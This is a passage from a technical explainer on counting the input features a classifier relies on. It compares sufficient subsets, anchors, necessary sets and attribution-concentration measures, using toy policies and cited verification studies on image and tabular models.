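The table compares three counts for the input with all nine cues on. For the anchors, each free cue is independently on with probability 1/2 under D, and the count is the number of cues in the shortest rule that reaches 95% precision.

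| Policy | Sufficient subset, rest masked to 0 | Proved for all completions | Anchor, fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONE-CUE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TALLY | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| ANY-CUE | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PARITY | 1 | 9 | 9 |

PARITY changes the most. Switching off any free cue reverses the decision, so a proved explanation has to fix all nine. An anchor also needs all nine, because setting even one cue by coin toss makes the output 1 only half the time.

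Five cues must be fixed on to guarantee TALLY's output, but four are enough for an anchor. With four fixed on, the output is 0 only if the other five are all off, which has a probability of 1/32, so the precision is 31/32, or 96.9%. With three fixed on, at least two of the other six must also be on. That fails in 7 of the 64 possible outcomes, so the precision is 57/64, or 89.1%, which is too low for an anchor.

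An anchor for ANY-CUE needs no conditions. With nothing fixed, ANY-CUE returns 0 only if all nine coins come up off. The empty rule therefore has a precision of 511/512, or 99.8%, so an anchor cannot distinguish ANY-CUE from a policy that ignores its input.

The lengths of these anchors depend on the coins' odds. If each free cue were on nine times in ten, TALLY would also get a count of 0, because at least five of the nine cues would be on 99.9% of the time. If each were on only one time in ten, TALLY would need five cues and ANY-CUE one, the same as the proved counts. The policies don't change between these cases, so an anchor's length means little unless the researchers also report how they generated the altered inputs.

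### Why the smallest subset is so hard to find

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. One such question is whether some set of ten cues keeps the network's decision when the others are masked to zero, since one run of the network is enough to check any proposed set. Finding the right ten can still take very long in the worst case. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that this problem is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in NP.

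For proved subsets, the question is whether there are ten cues that keep the decision for every completion of the others. Checking a proposed set is now slow too, because it means ruling out every completion that would change the decision. Questions about whether some choice works against every possible response, such as whether a chess move wins against every reply, belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in this class are much harder than those in NP, and Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest proved subset is one of them. The probabilistic version, which includes anchors, is also believed to be harder than NP, since checking a proposed set requires calculating what share of the completions keep the decision.

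Bassan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, finding a nearly smallest proved subset is just as hard as finding the smallest. This holds even if the subset may be larger than the smallest by a factor of roughly √n, where n is the number of cues. For an image of 1,024 pixels, that factor is roughly 32. A search may do much better on a typical network than on the hardest ones, but a general search has no useful guarantee of how close its count is to the true minimum.

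Finding a provably sufficient subset can be hard even with few cues. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) tried subsets from smallest to largest until one was provably sufficient. Within the time limit, the search finished for every input with 8 cues, 14 of 61 inputs with 13 cues, and none of 200 with 20 cues.

### Proved subsets for image classifiers

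In most work on larger networks, researchers therefore settle for minimal subsets and try to make the verifier faster. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues first simplify the network through abstraction, which merges hidden units that behave alike. They widen the merged network's output ranges to allow for the resulting error, so any subset that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original.

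If the verifier cannot confirm a subset on the merged network, it produces a possible exception and tests that exception on the original network. If the decision changes there, the cue has to stay fixed. Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged units and tries again, a step called refinement. In the toy example, the third input alone is sufficient, but the verifier cannot confirm this after merging because the possible scores for class 1 (4 to 28) and class 2 (17 to 59) overlap. After one refinement, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which no longer overlap, so the verifier can confirm that the third input is sufficient.

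The table gives average results for three small classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The subset sizes are those reached at time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively. The run times are for the full search on one image.

| Dataset | Pixels per image | Radius | Fixed pixels, ordinary loop | Fixed pixels, with abstraction | Seconds, ordinary loop | Seconds, with abstraction |
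|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.01 | 409 | 204 | 208 | 122 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 449 | 308 | 1,838 | 1,181 |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 0.01 | 502 | 231 | 23,504 | 10,235 |

Both methods end with the same subset if given enough time, so the difference in size only reflects how far each had got when time ran out. Even with abstraction, one traffic sign took almost three hours.

The size of the proved subset also depends on the order in which the loop tries the pixels. On the digits, the loop kept an average of 153 pixels when it first tried those to which the output was least sensitive, 176 when Shapley values set the order, and 231 when it went through the image from start to finish. A proved subset can therefore be much larger than the smallest one.

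Bassan and colleagues also checked subsets from two methods that offer no proof. The verifier could confirm only 25% of anchors on the digits, 3% on the objects and 17% on the traffic signs. For the sufficient input subsets of Carter and colleagues, the figures were 22%, 0% and 6%. Neither method aims for a guarantee, but their counts are usually too low to guarantee the decision, even when the other pixels barely change.

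Verifiers can also save time by reusing work from one query to the next. Many split the problem into cases according to which hidden units are active, and rule out combinations that no allowed input can produce. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, store these impossible combinations, called conflicts. If a later query allows only inputs that an earlier one allowed, the earlier conflicts are still impossible, so the verifier can skip them.

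Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on traffic signs, letting the free features take any value. They used the 70 of 1,000 images on which stored conflicts could help. Reusing the conflicts left an average of 844 features fixed, compared with 849 without reuse. Their reported speedup of up to 1.9 times comes from a different verification task, so the gain for proved subsets has been small so far. Because they count every timeout as a failure to release the features in question, some of the 844 may not be needed.

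### Additive models

The smallest subset is much easier to find if the network has a simple structure. A neural additive model gives each cue its own small network and adds up the results:

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The model adds one term per cue and returns 1 if the total is at least zero. Since the cues do not interact, the verifier can compute separately how far each term could fall if its cue were free to vary. The lowest possible total is the actual total minus the drops for the freed cues. To find the smallest subset of cues that guarantees this output when held fixed, the analyst frees the cues with the smallest drops first and stops before the total can fall below zero.

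TALLY has this form if its score is the number of cues that are on, minus five. With all nine on, the score is 4. Releasing a cue can lower it by 1, so four cues can be released, which leaves the five in the table above.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, applied this method to three tabular datasets, one on breast cancer and two on credit. The smallest subsets averaged 4.0, 3.8 and 5.6 cues. The ordinary remove-and-verify loop kept 16.6, 12.4 and 15.6 when it tried cues in the order of the table's columns. When it tried the least sensitive cues first, it kept 3.8 on one of the credit datasets, almost the true minimum, but still kept 16.3 on the breast cancer data. The new method took 36 to 318 seconds per input and was faster than the loop on two of the three datasets.

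They also replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples of each cue's values. The subsets shrank to 2.7 and 3.0 cues on the two credit datasets, but only 31% and 25% of them were provably sufficient. Samples can miss a narrow dip in one of the curves, which makes a cue look safe to release when it is not.

Real decisions often depend on combinations of cues, which a purely additive model cannot represent. Refaeli and colleagues added terms that depend on two or more cues. They prove that this makes the smallest subset as hard to find as in a general network, even if each term involves only a small, fixed number of cues. The problem becomes manageable if the cues fall into small groups that do not interact with each other. On nine datasets with such groups, the smallest subsets contained 1.6 to 31.3% of the cues, while the ordinary loop kept 2.4 to 66.3%.

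For models with more overlap between terms, Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter requirement they call strong sufficiency, which lets a free cue take different values in different terms. No real input can do that, so the requirement rules out some subsets that are in fact sufficient, and the resulting counts are upper limits.

Subset size also varied between equally accurate models. Three models of heart disease, one without interactions, one with all pairs and one with small groups, each classified 85.25% of patients correctly, but their subsets averaged 2.9, 3.8 and 2.5 cues respectively. The 3.8 is an upper limit, but the other two figures are true minimums, so the first and third models did need different numbers of cues on average.

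### How the radius changes the size

A wider radius allows more completions, so the subset may have to include more pixels. Suppose a policy answers "bright" if the average of 1,000 pixels is above 0.5. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and every pixel in the image is 0.7. With a radius of 0.01, the average cannot fall below 0.69, so no pixel has to be fixed. With a radius of 0.3, the free pixels can fall to 0.4, and 334 pixels have to be fixed to keep the average above 0.5. If the free pixels can take any value, 715 pixels have to be fixed. The policy uses all 1,000 pixels equally in each case.

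Real networks behave similarly. For the digit classifier in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the average subset grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. The count almost quadrupled even though the radius less than doubled. Sizes also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 96 pixels at the smallest radius.

For the heart disease model with all pairs of interactions, Refaeli and colleagues let each free continuous cue take any value between its lowest and highest in the training data, instead of moving by at most 0.1. The average subset grew from 29% to 61% of the 13 cues, or from about four to about eight.

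At a small enough radius, the count drops to zero for any ordinary network that scores one answer clearly above the others, because small changes to the input change its output only slightly. A small proved subset in a small neighbourhood is therefore mainly evidence that the decision is stable there. It is weak evidence of how many cues the network uses elsewhere in the input space.

Allowing every completion has the opposite drawback, because most ways of filling in hundreds of pixels produce images that no camera would take. A single completion that changes the answer is enough to keep a pixel in the subset, so a large count may mean that the network uses many pixels in ordinary images, or only that some strange pattern can mislead it. Anchors avoid this by sampling completions, but the samples are only as realistic as the method that generates them.

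### Networks trained to give their own short subset

Instead of searching for a subset after training, Bassan and colleagues, in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train the network to supply one. The network has two outputs, the usual prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for each cue. Cues that score at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, the network processes each input a second time with the other cues altered, and the training minimizes

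L = L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card

The first term penalizes wrong predictions, the second penalizes a change in prediction on the altered input, and the third penalizes large subsets. The weights λ and ξ balance the three terms.

In the main image experiments, an attack chose the altered values, looking for the changes of up to 0.12 per pixel that were most likely to disturb the prediction. The resulting subsets averaged 1.4% of the image for handwritten digits, 13.0% for CIFAR-10 and 0.5% for ImageNet. The prediction did not change under the attack for 99.3%, 90.4% and 80.9% of images, respectively. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on the digits but fell by 2.0 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. Producing a subset took a fraction of a millisecond, compared with minutes for some of the searches on ImageNet.

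Surviving an attack is weaker evidence than a proof, because an attack can miss an exception. On ordinary digit classifiers, 97.5% of anchors passed this attack at a radius of 0.12, whereas the verifier in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* could confirm only 25% at a radius of 0.01. The gap shows that the two tests are not interchangeable, but it does not show how many exceptions the attack missed, because the studies used different networks and a verifier can fail to confirm a subset that is sufficient.

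The 1.4% figure is also for a radius of only 0.12. The other pixels could change by no more than that, so most of the digit was still visible. When Bassan and colleagues instead trained a network with the other pixels set to zero, the average subset was 23.7% of the image. They attribute the increase to the zeros, which make the altered images unlike normal ones. A simpler explanation is that setting the other pixels to zero removes the rest of the digit.

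Random pixel values, on the other hand, gave subsets of only 0.65% of the image, about five pixels, with the prediction unchanged 99.1% of the time. Random noise hides the rest of the digit too, so visibility cannot be the whole explanation. The network was trained on such images throughout and may have learned to classify from a few pixels in a way that an ordinary classifier would not. The same training on film reviews produced the opposite pattern. Subsets averaged 29% of the text when a neutral mask token replaced the other words and 50% when random words did, probably because random words can carry their own sentiment.

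## Redundant evidence: several sufficient subsets and the cues a decision cannot lose

The search for a small sufficient subset gave a count of one cue for both ONE-CUE and ANY-CUE, because it stops at the first subset it finds and misses ANY-CUE's eight alternatives.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes the same problem in photographs. In some images, a small patch was enough for a network to recognize the object, but removing that patch did not lower the network's confidence because the rest of the image contained enough evidence.

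Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, prove that an input with n cues can have as many minimal sufficient subsets as there are ways to choose half of the cues (rounded down if n is odd). For nine cues the limit is 126, and TALLY reaches it because any five of its nine cues are sufficient. For 49 cues the limit is about 63 trillion, so practical searches look for only some of them.

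### Removing one subset at a time

The simplest approach is to find one subset, mask it, and search again among the remaining cues. Carter and colleagues do this with their backward search, stopping when the remaining cues no longer keep the decision. The subsets are disjoint, meaning that no cue belongs to two of them. Masking all of them together always changes the decision, so the decision needs at least some of the cues in them. In one beer review that a network rated as positive about aroma, Carter and colleagues found three disjoint groups of words, each enough on its own for that rating.

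For ANY-CUE, this procedure finds all nine one-cue subsets. For TALLY, it finds one five-cue subset and stops, because the remaining four cues are not enough. It misses the other 125 five-cue subsets. Camburu describes a toy model that rates the taste of a beer by the strongest opinion word linked to "tastes". The review "Tastes good, refreshing" has two minimal subsets, "tastes" with "good" and "tastes" with "refreshing". Both contain "tastes", so a search for disjoint subsets can return only one of them.

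### Beam search over image patches

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) looks for overlapping subsets as well. The study divided each ImageNet photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and tested VGGNet, a convolutional network. A set of patches counted as sufficient if the network kept at least 90% of its original confidence when the other patches were set to zero or heavily blurred.

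Even 49 patches have too many combinations to test, so the search uses beam search, which builds up several promising sets at once. A heatmap first gives each patch a rough importance score, and the search starts with several one-patch sets made from the highest-scoring patches. In each round, it tries adding each of the 15 highest-ranked unused patches to every set. It then keeps the 3 or 15 combinations with the highest confidence, depending on the setting, and repeats until they reach the threshold.

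*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* summarizes results for 5,000 images, although the original paper, by Shitole and colleagues, mentions the full validation set of 50,000. About 80% of the images had a sufficient subset of at most ten patches, or 20% of the pixels. About 30% had more than one subset when two subsets could share one patch. In the original paper's results for the wider beam, that share fell to about 18% when subsets could not overlap. The original paper also reports averages of 1.9 subsets per image without overlap and 4.5 with it, which are hard to reconcile with these percentages.

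A structured attention graph displays the subsets. Each minimal subset is at the top, and arrows lead down to versions with one more patch removed, each labelled with the network's confidence. The graph therefore shows both the alternative subsets and how much each one depends on its individual patches. In a user study, people predicted how the network would respond to partly covered images. The graphs raised their accuracy from 57% to 86%, while ordinary heatmaps made no significant difference.

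Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, extended the method from single decisions to whole classes. They replaced the grid with irregular image regions. For one picture of a bee-eater, they found three minimal subsets for a ResNet50 network's decision. They then translated the regions into body parts, such as head, wing and beak, and selected a short list of part combinations that together covered as many of the class's images as possible. They point out that a combination may also fit other classes, so the list does not reproduce the network's policy.

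### Search guided by causal responsibility

A fixed grid can miss a subset that crosses the borders between patches. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening avoid this with MULTEX, a tool that searches a map of each pixel's causal responsibility. A cue has more responsibility when fewer other cues have to change before it becomes decisive, as with the voters in the 11–0 election. Exact values take too long to compute for images, so MULTEX uses the approximate ranking from ReX.

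MULTEX reveals a circular area of the image at a random position and masks everything else. If the network does not give its original answer, MULTEX enlarges the circle. If that fails too, it moves the circle towards pixels with higher average responsibility. Once the network gives its original answer, MULTEX rebuilds the area, starting with the most responsible pixels, and stops when they are enough to produce that answer. It repeats this search from several starting points, then selects as many of the resulting subsets as it can within a chosen limit on overlap.

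Chockler and colleagues tested ResNet50 on 3,923 ImageNet images, counting only subsets that did not overlap and that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. MULTEX found more than one such subset for 48% of the images, compared with 30% for the patch search. Without the confidence requirement, MULTEX found more than one for 92%, and three was the most common number. The measured redundancy therefore depends heavily on the confidence threshold.

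The comparison between the two tools is approximate. The patch search checks the network's confidence in the original label but does not require that label to be the top answer. At the 90% setting, 6% of its ImageNet subsets gave a different top answer.

Alternative subsets can also reveal errors that a single subset would hide. For a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "racket", MULTEX found three subsets. Two included part of the racket, but the third showed part of the tennis player's shorts, and the network gave it slightly higher confidence (0.25, versus about 0.23 for the others).

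Redundancy also varies with the network and the task. In the same study, a vision transformer had fewer alternative subsets per image than ResNet50. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) reports no images with multiple sufficient subsets in its two datasets, one of brain scans and one of skin lesions.

### Necessary sets and the duality

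When a decision has several sufficient subsets, changing one cue may leave another subset intact. To change the decision, the analyst has to disrupt every subset at once. A minimal necessary set is a group of cues that can change the decision when they are changed together, but can't if any cue is left out of the group. Researchers often call it a contrastive explanation.

Every necessary set shares at least one cue with every proved sufficient subset. Suppose a necessary set N and a sufficient subset S had no cue in common. We could then change the decision by changing only the cues in N, leaving every cue in S at its original value. But S guarantees the decision whatever values the other cues take, so this is impossible.

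Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove a stronger result called minimal hitting-set duality. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection. The minimal necessary sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient subsets, and vice versa. A complete list of either kind therefore determines the other.

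*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates this with a policy that has three on/off cues. The policy returns 1 if cue 3 is on or if cues 1 and 2 are both on. For the input with only cue 1 on, the output is 0. Cues 2 and 3 form the only minimal sufficient subset, because the output stays at 0 as long as both are off. Switching either of them on changes the output, so the minimal necessary sets are {2} and {3}.

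The same policy has redundant evidence when all three cues are on and the output is 1. The minimal sufficient subsets are now {3} and {1, 2}, so cue 3 alone is enough to keep the decision. Changing the decision requires changing cue 3 and at least one of the other two, so the minimal necessary sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

The duality also gives lower limits, which searches for small subsets do not. If a decision has four proved sufficient subsets, no two of which share a cue, at least four cues must change to alter it. If it has four necessary sets, no two of which share a cue, every sufficient subset must contain at least four cues.

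*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) explains that finding necessary sets first, then computing the smallest set that contains at least one cue from each, is often faster than searching for the smallest sufficient subset directly. The second step is hard in the worst case, but existing optimization programs can often solve it.

According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a cue belongs to some minimal sufficient subset exactly when it belongs to some minimal necessary set. Counting the distinct cues across all sets of either kind therefore gives the same total for a decision. With all cues on, that total is 1 for ONE-CUE and 9 for each of the other three example policies.

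### Complete sets for images

Researchers usually find a necessary set in an image by masking pixels until the label changes. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a method that looked for the smallest region whose removal would lower the network's confidence. The masks it found tended to disrupt the important features without covering them, and the network could not recognize the object confidently from the masked region alone. A small necessary set of this kind may therefore reveal little about where the evidence is.

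*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* combines the two requirements. A complete set of pixels gives the original label when the network receives only those pixels, and masking them in the full image changes the label. A 1-complete set must also reproduce the original confidence, to four decimal places in the experiments.

The tool again uses the responsibility ranking from ReX. Starting with the most responsible pixels, it copies them onto a blank image and masks them in the original. It stops when the model gives the copied pixels the original label with enough confidence and no longer gives that label to the masked image. To reach a 1-complete set, it then adds pixels until the confidence matches that for the original image.

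Across three networks and three datasets, the sufficient sets averaged 2,173 pixels, or about 4% of the image, while the 1-complete sets averaged about 53%. For one photograph of a washbasin, ResNet50's confidence was 0.60 on the full image but 0.04 on the sufficient set. Its confidence on the complete set was 0.76, and masking that set changed the label to "toilet seat". Reproducing the original 0.60 required 82% of the image. The extra pixels lowered the confidence, even though the network also labelled them "washbasin" when given them alone.

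The 53% shows that a small set can preserve a label without preserving the rest of the network's response. A typical decision may depend on fewer pixels than that, because the procedure adds pixels in a fixed order until the confidence happens to match, and a smaller set might match it too. The size of the sufficient sets also depends on the ranking. With rankings from LIME, another explanation method, they averaged 14% of the image instead of 4%, although the 1-complete sets were almost the same size, at 54%.

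When masked cues are set to zero, the smallest complete sets for the four example policies contain 1, 5, 9 and 1 cues. Requiring both properties separates ANY-CUE from ONE-CUE, but PARITY still has a count of 1 because its decision stays the same when only one cue is on and changes when only that cue is turned off.

### When restoring more of the image changes the label

It may seem obvious that if a few pixels are enough for a label, those pixels plus some more of the same image must also be enough. A classifier for which this always holds is monotonic, and image classifiers are not. In the same study, ResNet50 labelled a full photograph "ladybug" and gave the same label to a small sufficient subset of its pixels. When the researchers restored 20 more pixels from the photograph, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. (A caption in the paper gives the number as 10.)

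This undermines the usual interpretation of a count, because a small set of pixels can keep a label that a larger part of the image containing them loses. For the ladybug, the label holds for the small subset, fails with 20 more pixels, and holds again for the whole image. No single number of pixels is therefore a threshold for keeping the label.

The number of alternatives also becomes ambiguous. In PARITY, with masked cues set to zero, leaving any odd number of cues unmasked keeps the output at 1, and masking one more changes it to 0. That gives 256 sufficient subsets from which no single cue can be dropped, but only the nine one-cue subsets contain no smaller sufficient subset. An analyst could therefore report 256 alternatives or 9, depending on whether the search tries removing only one cue at a time or checks every smaller subset.

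The duality can also fail. In PARITY, cue 1 is sufficient when the rest are masked, and cue 2 is necessary because masking it alone changes the decision, yet the two sets share no cue. The earlier proof does not apply because cue 1 does not guarantee the decision. The output is 0 if an odd number of the other cues stay on. The lower limits based on the duality fail for the same reason.

One remedy is to require a subset to keep the label no matter how much of the rest of the image is visible. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* proves that such a subset overlaps every necessary set, even when the classifier is not monotonic. But an image has far too many partial maskings to test them all. The paper's tool checks only two images at each step, so its sets are approximations without this guarantee.

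### Reporting size, alternatives and necessary sets together

The subsets in the next table are proved sufficient, so the duality holds for all four policies. The last column gives the smallest number of cue flips that can change the decision, which is the size of the smallest necessary set.

| Policy | Size of smallest sufficient subset | Number of minimal sufficient subsets | Fewest flips that change the decision |
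|---|---|---|---|
| ONE-CUE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TALLY | 5 | 126 | 5 |
| ANY-CUE | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| PARITY | 9 | 1 | 1 |

A low number in the last column can mean that the decision depends on one cue, as in ONE-CUE, or that it depends on every cue and has no redundancy, as in PARITY.

The size and number of minimal sufficient subsets are not always enough to tell two policies apart. Suppose one policy returns 1 if cue 1 and at least one of cues 2 and 3 are on, and another returns 1 if cues 1 and 2 are both on or cues 3 and 4 are both on. With every cue on, each policy has two minimal sufficient subsets of two cues. Switching off cue 1 changes the first decision, but changing the second takes two flips because its subsets share no cue. Listing the necessary set also shows that the first decision cannot lose cue 1.

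The number of sufficient subsets also helps distinguish policies. A policy that needs any two of three cues has two-cue subsets and takes two flips to change, like the policy with separate pairs. But it has three such subsets drawn from three cues, while the policy with separate pairs has two drawn from four.

For a large network, a search can usually only bound these numbers. As with sufficient subsets, the size of the smallest necessary set it finds is an upper limit on the true minimum size. The number of distinct minimal subsets it finds is a lower limit on the total.

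## How concentrated attribution scores are

Attribution methods score every cue, whereas a sufficient or necessary set only includes or excludes each one. The scores can therefore show that a decision relies heavily on two cues and slightly on a thousand others. Scores are concentrated when a few cues account for most of the total, and several formulas convert that concentration into a number of cues.

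### Integrated gradients

A gradient, which describes the effect of a small change, can be zero at the actual input even for an important cue, because the output may already be as high as it can go. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, f is the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a program computes the gradient at several points on the line, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the cue's total change. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

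Suppose a network outputs the sum of two cues, capped at 1, and both cues equal 1. Flipping either cue alone doesn't change the output, so single flips miss both cues, as they do in ANY-CUE. Averaging the gradients along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each cue a score of 0.5, because both gradients are 1 until the sum reaches the cap at the halfway point and 0 after that.

A cue that equals its baseline value always scores zero, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. With an all-black baseline, the black pixels of a black cat score zero even if the network uses them to recognize the cat.

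### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a game among its players. In attribution, the cues are the players:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of cues that leaves out cue i, n is the number of cues, and v(S) is the output when only the cues in S are present. The weights make φᵢ the average change in output from adding cue i when the cues are added one at a time in random order.

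The value function v must define what it means for the other cues to be absent. Sarpong and Commey describe three common choices. One replaces the absent cues with a fixed baseline, another averages the output over replacement values, and a third averages over real inputs that share the values of the cues in S. The last two give the same scores only when the cues are statistically independent.

This choice can change the count. Suppose a policy copies cue 1 and ignores cue 2, but the two cues always match in the data and are on half the time. Drawing replacement values separately for each cue gives cue 1 a score of 0.5 and cue 2 a score of 0. Averaging over real inputs gives each cue 0.25, because either one reveals the value of the other, so the count is two even though the policy uses only one cue.

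An exact calculation needs v for every subset of cues, which means 512 subsets for nine cues and far too many for an image. SHAP, a widely used program, therefore approximates the values. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared SHAP's scores with the exact values for classifiers small enough to calculate them. The scores essentially never matched the exact values, and they almost never put the cues in the same order.

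### Turning scores into a number of cues

Scores can be negative, so the usual first step is to take each cue's share of the total absolute score:

pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σ|aⱼ|

where aᵢ is the attribution of cue i. Three formulas then give a number of cues:

- exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy
- 1 / Σ pᵢ²
- the smallest number of cues whose shares add up to at least 90%

The first two formulas give effective numbers, which both equal k when k cues have equal shares and the others have none. The second formula squares the shares, which gives small ones very little weight, so it gives the lower number when the nonzero shares are unequal.

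Six cues with scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 1.43, and its exponential is 4.2. The squared scores add up to 0.315, and the reciprocal of that sum is 3.2. The four highest scores add up to exactly 0.9, so the third count is 4.

Researchers often report the Gini index instead, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It runs from 0, when every cue has the same score, to nearly 1, when one cue out of many has the entire score. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, give the formula

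G = 1 − 2 Σ p₍ₖ₎ (d − k + 0.5) / d

where d is the number of cues and p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest share. For the six cues, G is 0.45. If the input also contains 94 cues with a score of zero, G rises to 0.97, although the decision relies on the same six cues as before. The other three results do not change. The Gini index is therefore not a count, and comparing it between inputs of different sizes can be misleading.

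Multiplying 1 − G by the number of cues removes this problem. The result is 3.3 with or without the 94 extra cues, and it equals k when k cues share the score equally.

The formulas can still disagree widely when many cues have tiny scores, as pixels usually do. The last column of the table is for an input with one cue that scores 1 and 10,000 that score 0.0001 each, so the weak cues together make up half the total score.

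| Measure | Six cues | Six cues and 94 zeros | One strong cue and 10,000 weak ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of entropy | 4.2 | 4.2 | 200 |
| 1 / sum of squared shares | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Cues needed for 90% | 4 | 4 | 8,001 |
| Gini index | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Number of cues × (1 − Gini) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5,002 |

The same scores can indicate that the decision depends on four cues or on 8,001, depending on the formula used to count them. A reported count therefore means little unless the researchers name the formula, and a plot of the sorted scores is more informative than any single number.

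### The effective number for the example policies

With all nine cues on and an all-off baseline, cue 1 in ONE-CUE has a Shapley value of 1 and the other cues have 0. The other three policies treat all nine cues alike, so each cue has the same Shapley value. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1, so that value is 1/9. The table compares the effective number with two earlier counts.

| Policy | Sufficient subset, rest masked to 0 | Proved for all completions | Effective number |
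|---|---|---|---|
| ONE-CUE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TALLY | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| ANY-CUE | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| PARITY | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The effective number distinguishes ANY-CUE from ONE-CUE, which neither search for a small subset did. But it measures how widely the credit is spread, so it doesn't show how many cues are enough for the decision, which is five for TALLY, one for ANY-CUE and nine for PARITY.

The effective number also treats opposing evidence differently from a search for a small subset. In the earlier example of a policy that adds up 60 cues in favour and 40 against, the search kept only ten cues. The Shapley values of the total are 1 for each cue in favour and −1 for each cue against, so the effective number is 100.

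Because shares always add up to 1, the effective number doesn't measure how much the cues change the output. If a fair coin sets each absent cue on or off, instead of the cue being left off, ANY-CUE returns 1 with probability 511/512 before any cue is known. The nine cues' scores then add up to only 1/512, but the effective number is still 9.

PARITY shows how scores can cancel. As the cues are switched on one by one, the output alternates between 1 and 0, so a cue adds 1 in an odd position and subtracts 1 in an even one. There are five odd positions and four even ones, so each cue's average score is 1/9. With ten cues, all on, there are five of each, and every cue scores zero. The effective number is then undefined, although switching off any cue would still reverse the decision.

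### Training that concentrates the scores

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* that adversarial training can concentrate attribution scores. In this method, an attack alters every training example to increase the network's error as much as possible while changing each cue by at most ε, and the network learns from the altered examples.

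Their theory covers single-layer networks, in which each cue has one weight. The most harmful attack shifts every cue by the full ε against the correct answer. During training, a cue's average association with the label pulls its weight away from zero, and the attack pulls it back with a strength proportional to ε. If the association is weaker than ε, the weight tends to shrink towards zero. In these networks, integrated gradients divide the output among the cues in proportion to each cue's weight times its distance from its baseline, so cues with tiny weights get tiny scores.

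Chalasani and colleagues also tested convolutional networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Adversarial training raised the Gini index of the attribution scores, with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. This held for both integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values. ℓ1 regularization, which penalizes large weights directly, worked almost as well for single-layer models but much less well for the convolutional networks.

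In a single-layer network, a smaller weight on a cue means that the output depends less on it. The theory does not establish this for deeper networks. Adversarial training may lead them to use fewer pixels, or it may mainly reduce random variation in their gradients, which would also concentrate the scores.

Suwal and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 that recognized ten kinds of object, removing the smallest 10 to 70% of its weights and then retraining it. Accuracy stayed between 83.1 and 85.6%, while the Gini index of the attribution scores rose. For integrated gradients, the index peaked at about 20% pruning. They also removed the highest-scoring pixels to check whether the network needed them. Up to 20% pruning, this test gave almost the same result as for the original network, so the scores had become more concentrated without becoming noticeably better at identifying the pixels that mattered.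 The clearest improvement on this test came at 50 to 70% pruning.

Integrated gradients also gave more concentrated scores than plain gradients for every version of the network. Both methods scored the same decisions, so the difference cannot come from the number of cues the network used.

### Disagreement between methods and measures

Attribution methods often rank the same cues differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. For the same prediction, the median rank correlation between two methods was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Sarpong and Commey attribute much of this disagreement to differences in how the methods define absence and which baselines they use. If so, averaging the rankings would not reveal a true ranking, because the methods measure different things.

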